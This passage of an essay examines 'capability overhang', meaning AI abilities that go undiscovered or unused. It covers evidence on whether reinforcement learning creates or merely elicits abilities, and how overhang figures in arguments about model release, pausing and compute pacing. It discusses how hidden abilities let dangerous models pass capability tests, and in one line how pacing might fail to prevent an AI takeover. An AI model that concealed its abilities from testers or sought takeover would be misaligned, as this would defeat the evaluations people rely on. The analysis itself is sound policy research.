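It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning, the method behind much of the recent progress in mathematical reasoning and programming, creates new abilities or brings out existing ones. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. If training only increases the frequency of solutions the model could already produce, the model had a large overhang beforehand, and a user could have found many of the same solutions by trying repeatedly. If training creates new abilities, nobody could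 have found them in the earlier model with a reasonable number of attempts.

Yue and colleagues tested this with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p:

**pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose the model is given two such problems, and reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 60 percent on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 1 to 30 percent, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts drops from 92 to about 50 percent.

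Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that involve images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models they were trained from overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. In programming, a wrong answer rarely passes all the tests. The evidence that the base models already contained the trained models' lines of reasoning is weaker, since part of it comes from only two competition problems.

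They also found that after reinforcement learning, the models' scores on one attempt were still more than 40 points below what the base model could reach in 256 attempts. This gap is an overhang in the sense defined above, with a budget of 256 attempts. To benefit from it, though, a user needs some way to pick out the correct attempt.

Several researchers disagree that reinforcement learning is so limited. The 2025 paper on ProRL, a method that continues the training for much longer, argued that the trained model could solve some problems that the base model failed even after many attempts. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL's improvement was on puzzles where the base model did poorly, such as two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. In that paper's own experiments, training in stages brought a model to a 100 percent pass rate on an unfamiliar family of synthetic problems.

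Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch so that they could see exactly what it had learned. They taught it to shorten strings of letters by simple rules, one step at a time. Then they rewarded it for reaching the right final letter within 256 tokens, including on some problems where the step-by-step route was too long to fit. Before the reward training, the model solved 17.5 percent of the test problems in 1,024 attempts per problem, and none at the two hardest levels. Afterward, it could solve such problems reliably within 16 attempts.

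It did this by combining rules. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the model can learn to turn "bae" into "a" in one step. Nobody had shown it such shortcuts, and they became common only late in training. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on problems about simplifying logical circuits. The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build new procedures, but the length limit matters a great deal. With a few more steps, the original model might have solved some of the hard problems without shortcuts.

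*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism, in which the model gets better at small steps and can then combine them. This makes the dispute hard to settle, because a long solution succeeds only if every step is right. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it succeeds in 36 percent of attempts. Someone who tests the earlier model 1,024 times will almost certainly see no successes and conclude that the later model's ability is new, although the earlier model could already do each step half the time.

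The broadest comparison from 2026 supports the view that reinforcement learning mostly reveals abilities the base model already has. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 publicly released models with the base models they started from, on physics and mathematics. After subtracting the problems that only the base model could solve, the problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 points to the trained model's score. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that seemed to be beyond the base model, and only 3.5 percent still seemed so. The base models in this study had already learned to reason at length, many of them from stronger models, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

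Mao and colleagues provide stranger evidence for the same view. They trained two copies of OLMo on the same answers with the same random rewards, which contained no information about which answers were correct. One copy came from the end of OLMo's main training and the other from slightly later, after it had begun training on selected, higher-quality material. The best of 16 runs took the later copy from 13.5 to 80 percent, while the earlier copy never ended above 9.5 percent.

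It is hard to see how coin tosses could teach arithmetic, so the later copy must have been close to doing it already. The 80 percent result shows that the ability was within reach, but it is a poor estimate of what a user could expect from trying this once. The average gain across the copy's 16 runs was only 4.5 points, and identifying the good run requires marking its answers on a test.

On balance, reinforcement learning as developers have mostly used it seems to make a model's existing abilities more reliable. Under favourable conditions, it can also combine existing skills into new abilities. Either way, a model that has learned the component skills is much closer to having an ability than one that hasn't, even if both currently score zero on tests of it.

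### How large the overhang is now

Most of the gains Davidson and colleagues listed are from GPT-3 and GPT-4 generation models, and developers have since trained some of the same habits into their models. All the base models in Yang's main comparison write out long reasoning without being told to, so adding Kojima and colleagues' sentence to the prompt would presumably elicit little more ability from them.

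The amount of text a model may write still makes a large difference. With a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, Yang's base models finished only 12 to 65 percent of their physics solutions, but with 16,000 they finished 82 to 93 percent. Yang also selected problems on which reinforcement learning had helped at the 4,000-token limit. The base models' score on these rose from 0.44 to 0.80 when the limit was raised to 64,000, compared with 0.68 for the trained models at 4,000. The average gain over all problems would be smaller, since Yang selected these because training had helped on them. Still, a tester who allowed only 4,000 tokens would have concluded that the base models couldn't solve many problems for which they just needed more tokens.

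There is no comparable figure for agent scaffolds, partly because the usual measure, compute-equivalent gain, does not apply to them. A bare language model cannot browse the web or run code, and no amount of extra training compute would change that. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing different scaffolds on the same tasks instead. With the model held fixed, that would give a lower limit on the overhang, since somebody may always build a better scaffold.

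The 2026 experiments described here also used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the strongest systems now in use. Larger models have often gained more from prompting and tools, which would make the overhang larger at the frontier. However, the leading companies have a strong incentive to draw out as much ability as they can before they sell a model, and any ability they find is no longer part of the overhang.

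## How capability overhang is used in arguments about release and pausing

A company that cannot find all of its model's abilities can keep testing the model in-house, or release it and let the public find the rest. People who favour early release argue that it lets society encounter new abilities a few at a time, while each is still fairly weak.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made this case in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that is generally smarter than humans. He proposed releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems and learning from operating each one. He argued that this would give people and governments time to see the benefits and harms, adapt the economy and write rules "while the stakes are relatively low". He said OpenAI would change its plans if releases began to do more harm than good,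 for example by speeding up an unsafe race.

The argument is strongest if the public finds or spreads abilities that developers miss or neglect, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) recalls that several people independently discovered step-by-step reasoning within two months of GPT-3's release. OpenAI's staff had discussed the technique before they trained the model. Kojima and colleagues made it famous only in 2022, partly because few people had access to GPT-3 and partly because the technique did not yet work very well. Wider access would probably have shortened the delay.

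In a footnote to his essay, Altman (2023) made a different argument, about hardware. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early arrival of AGI and a slow transition to much stronger systems, partly because an early arrival means "less of a compute overhang". This is Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning, and it does not depend on hidden abilities, so someone could accept the case for gradual release and still want AGI to arrive late.

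In the replies to *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, a copy of the essay on LessWrong, one reader thought the opposite of the footnote was true. If AGI came very soon, this reader argued, developers would still be spending far less on chips than they could, so they could scale it up quickly. Another reader took Altman to be thinking of a ten-year delay, after which AGI might run on a laptop. Both can be right, because the first reader was considering how many more existing chips developers could buy, while the second expected chips to improve.

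A third reader pointed out that Altman was raising money to manufacture AI chips, which would add to the hardware he was worried about. Lovely made the same objection in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*. Altman could answer that chips in constant use are not an overhang. By 2026 there was indeed a shortage, a change reflected in the title of Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). But that answer holds only while demand keeps up with chip production.

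### Using up the easy gains early

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped start the testing group ARC Evals, made a more detailed case for drawing abilities out early. He focused on agents, which are language models in scaffolds that let them carry out long tasks. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models, and he argued that spending only millions on agents would leave "dry tinder". Once agents looked profitable, investment would rise quickly and performance would jump. In his view, work on agents in 2023 would use up some of the easy improvements and so slow later progress.

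Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. Let *r* be the number of days that come back, and let each of them be worth *v* times as much as a day now. Then, measured in present days:

**net benefit = r × v − 1**

He thought a later day might be worth twice as much for technical safety work, because researchers would be studying systems much closer to the dangerous ones. He thought the ratio was higher for policy, because governments respond to what AI can already do. With *v* at 2, the net benefit is zero if *r* is 0.5, 0.8 of a day if *r* is 0.9, and −0.6 of a day if *r* is 0.2. This helps explain why he was ambivalent about improving agents and advised against doing it as a safety measure.

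The trade cannot work for AI as a whole. If every part of the field moved ahead by a day, powerful AI would arrive a day sooner and no time would be regained later. Christiano recognised this, and expected more and better chips to lose time overall, so his argument does not support Altman's chip plans. It applies to neglected areas, and agents are no longer neglected. The business analyst Ben Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, attributes the sudden usefulness of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 more to changes in Claude Code, the company's scaffold for programming, than to the model itself. That looks like a small version of the jump Christiano wanted to avoid.

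The usual reply to these arguments is that early release leaves less time before more capable AI arrives. One reader of Altman's essay thought ChatGPT had greatly accelerated the race between companies and made coordination harder, and suspected that Altman was rationalising what OpenAI wanted to do anyway. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to behave very well at some later stage of climate change but carries on as normal until then.

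Christiano conceded that better agents would attract investment and leave less time to prepare. He was much more confident about sharing information on what models can do. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times the harm from any acceleration, because the people building AI fastest already know the models well and most others do not. The argument for sharing this information is the stronger part of his case. Publishing a test result reveals less than publishing the scaffold behind it, though he admitted the two can be hard to separate. ARC Evals left transcripts and the details of its agents out of a report it published the day after his post.

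He also thought agents were unusually safe because they work in steps that people can read. In the comments on Christiano's post, one reader expected developers to train agents end to end with reinforcement learning instead. Developers have since used a lot of reinforcement learning, which weakens this part of the argument, although models still write out much of their reasoning.

### Release decisions when some abilities are unknown

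Companies usually test a model for dangerous abilities and release it if the results stay below some limit. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a stronger rule, under which all leading developers would stop certain work whenever one of them discovered a sufficiently dangerous ability. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out that commitments tied to a model's abilities rely on accurate tests, and considers the tests "not on track" for that role.

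Hidden abilities make such rules err towards release, and the error can be large. A company can test a model honestly, see it pass, and still release something dangerous. Two months after GPT-4 came out, Yao and colleagues published a search scaffold that raised GPT-4's success rate on the Game of 24, a harmless number puzzle, about tenfold. A similar gain in a model's ability to break into computers would be dangerous.

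A release rule therefore needs an allowance for methods that nobody has found yet:

**tested score + later gains from better methods < danger limit**

Suppose a company sets its limit at 50 percent on a hacking test, and its model scores 30 percent. If better scaffolds add 10 points a year, the model reaches the limit in two years. A company that runs the model on its own computers can retest it every few months and restrict or withdraw it in time. If the company has published the weights (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), other people have copies that nobody can recall.

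Anyone with the weights can train the model further, usually at little cost. Testers should therefore use a larger testing budget for a model with public weights and include further training in their tests. A safety margin that is adequate for a hosted model may be much too small for one with public weights.

Published weights help outsiders find abilities, because researchers can study and modify the model in ways that a hosted service does not allow. But most of what Altman wanted from early release, such as public familiarity and practical experience, requires only access to the model. He made this distinction himself, writing that OpenAI had been wrong to think it should release everything and should work out how to share access safely.

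OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, at first publishing only a smaller version. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company later called this "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, replied that the staged release had already followed the gradual approach it now recommends.

### OpenAI's new meaning

Jack Clark saw capability overhang as a reason for caution. In December 2025, OpenAI began using the phrase for the adoption gap instead. Its *AI for self empowerment* (January 2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. The remedy for an overhang defined this way is to use AI more.

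OpenAI's evidence is in its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), which counts the tokens that models use for reasoning before they answer. Among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as many as a typical subscriber. Leading countries used three times as many per user as lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam, none of them rich, had the highest averages.

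The definition compares what users do with what the models can do, but these figures only compare users with each other, which is why OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy. If every subscriber doubled their use, the ratio would still be seven, and if only the heavy users cut back, the overhang would appear to shrink. The heise article *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* adds that nobody can derive an effect on productivity from such numbers. OpenAI also reports that 19 percent of active users on its plan for large organisations have never used data analysis, but some of them may have no data to analyse.

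OpenAI offered governments programmes in education, health, job skills, cybersecurity and disaster response. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, George Osborne (2026), a former British finance minister who runs the company's work with governments, warned that countries could fall behind in ways "difficult to reverse". For Europe, OpenAI's *The next chapter for AI in the EU* recommends national plans for AI in education, a skills qualification portable across borders, and official measurement of adoption. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, Simo (2026) gave the overhang as a reason to turn ChatGPT into a "personal super-assistant". Some of this may be good advice, but nearly all of it would also increase OpenAI's sales.

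The technology analyst Benedict Evans suspects that talk of a "capability gap" is a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI has no clear product-market fit, meaning a product that clearly meets a demand. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, published in February 2026, he noted that ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users but that only 5 percent of users paid. Four in five users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. A better model may not help someone who can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT this week, and a chatbot may be the wrong product for them.

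OpenAI's data can't distinguish people who haven't learned to use a tool from people who don't want it. An experiment could, for instance by giving some users training and others a differently designed product, then checking who was still active months later. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, partly agreed with Evans, writing that raw intelligence "won't be enough" without better products. If Evans is right, the models may still have the abilities, but turning them into economic value will take new inventions as well as user training.

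### Two kinds of overhang in the pacing debate

By the summer of 2026, people were using both meanings to argue about slowing AI. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described the leading companies as "sort of paused". The companies had no formal agreement, but the White House planned to vet the strongest models before wide release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry body to test them.

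Ethan Mollick, who studies innovation at the Wharton School, thinks the focus on future models distracts from existing ones. He told Knowledge at Wharton that ten years of disruption would follow even if development stopped today. Mollick (2026), in *The Overhang*, defines the term much as OpenAI does, but one of his examples is closer to the older sense. He asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, for a trailer for his new book, and it built an animated scene in Blender, a complicated 3D program that he hadn't known it could operate. OpenAI may well have known, but Mollick's argument depends only on such abilities often surprising expert users.

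Mimsical's *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement* describes a clearer case of discovery, which Mollick also calls a capability overhang. Users of Claude Code found a way to make it produce finished programs without human help.

In an interview with Reed recorded in June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, said that governments should slow AI development now, and that stopping all new training would mean giving up less than people fear because of a "massive product overhang". He said people would keep getting better at using the existing models even if training stopped for ten years. Asked why this wasn't already visible in growth statistics, he pointed to how much people were doing with AI in programming and analysis. That is decent evidence that the models are useful, but it doesn't show how large the remaining gains are. He readily admitted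 that stronger models would do more.

Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects a pause partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Irving's argument addresses only the first of these common objections, because a large adoption gap means that many of the benefits would come even during a pause.

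Thompson uses the gap to explain why the companies might like a slowdown. He believes Amodei's concern for safety is sincere, but thinks models have improved so fast that overhangs have become a business problem for the leading laboratories. Slower progress, in his view, would reduce them. This commercial benefit is weak evidence about whether pacing is wise, but it suggests that companies might agree to it more readily than expected, and that outsiders should check whether the terms favour the leading firms.

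| Argument | What it assumes about hidden abilities | What it assumes about adoption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, on gradual release | Public use brings out what tests miss | Society adapts by living with AI | Release models in steps |
| Christiano | Better scaffolds could get much more from existing models | Success attracts investment | Share what models can do |
| Mollick | Expert users still meet surprises | Few people use even the known abilities | Existing models will change work anyway |
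| Irving | People will keep finding better ways to use models | Use is far below what is possible | A pause is affordable |
| Thompson | None needed | Models improve faster than businesses can absorb them | A slowdown also suits the laboratories |

The effects of a pause depend heavily on which kind of overhang is larger. If most of the unused potential consists of known abilities, stopping training leaves the world with familiar models and years of economic gains. If much of it is still undiscovered, the same models will keep becoming more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, while training is stopped. Irving's ten years of learning would presumably include both. Christiano argued similarly in 2023 that if existing models could already transform the world with the right scaffold, the most important thing was to notice this and slow down before training stronger ones.

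In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) prefers pacing, or choosing a speed for development, to a pause after which development resumes from a worse position. But most pacing proposals limit compute for research, and people can find hidden abilities without doing research at an AI company. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the AI Futures Project's plan of November 2026, shows the difficulty. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, auditors would check, and much of the compute would move from improving AI to serving customers and safety research. In one illustration, the share for improving AI falls from 64 to 19 percent, while the share for customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion of AI-driven progress by a year. They think this is probably too little to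 prevent an AI takeover unless governments use the time to agree on something more durable.

Moving compute to customers would slow the creation of new models and probably speed up the discovery of what existing ones can do. In the illustration, customers get about 2.7 times as much compute, which they could spend on longer reasoning, more attempts and better scaffolds. A start-up using a hosted model to search for a better scaffold would count as a customer, while a laboratory doing the same work in-house would use up its research allowance. An advantage is that outsiders would discover abilities gradually, when much stronger models were not imminent, but the laboratory might be among the last to learn what its own models can do.

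The plan could hamper safety testing too. Larsen and Dean count compute as capabilities research if it helps improve AI at all, even when it also helps safety. A thorough search for dangerous abilities often produces better prompts and scaffolds, so it might fall under the cap and have to compete with product work for compute. Larsen and Dean acknowledge that their definition has many edge cases. Safety testing of this kind probably needs an exemption, with auditors checking that the methods testers find don't go straight into new products.
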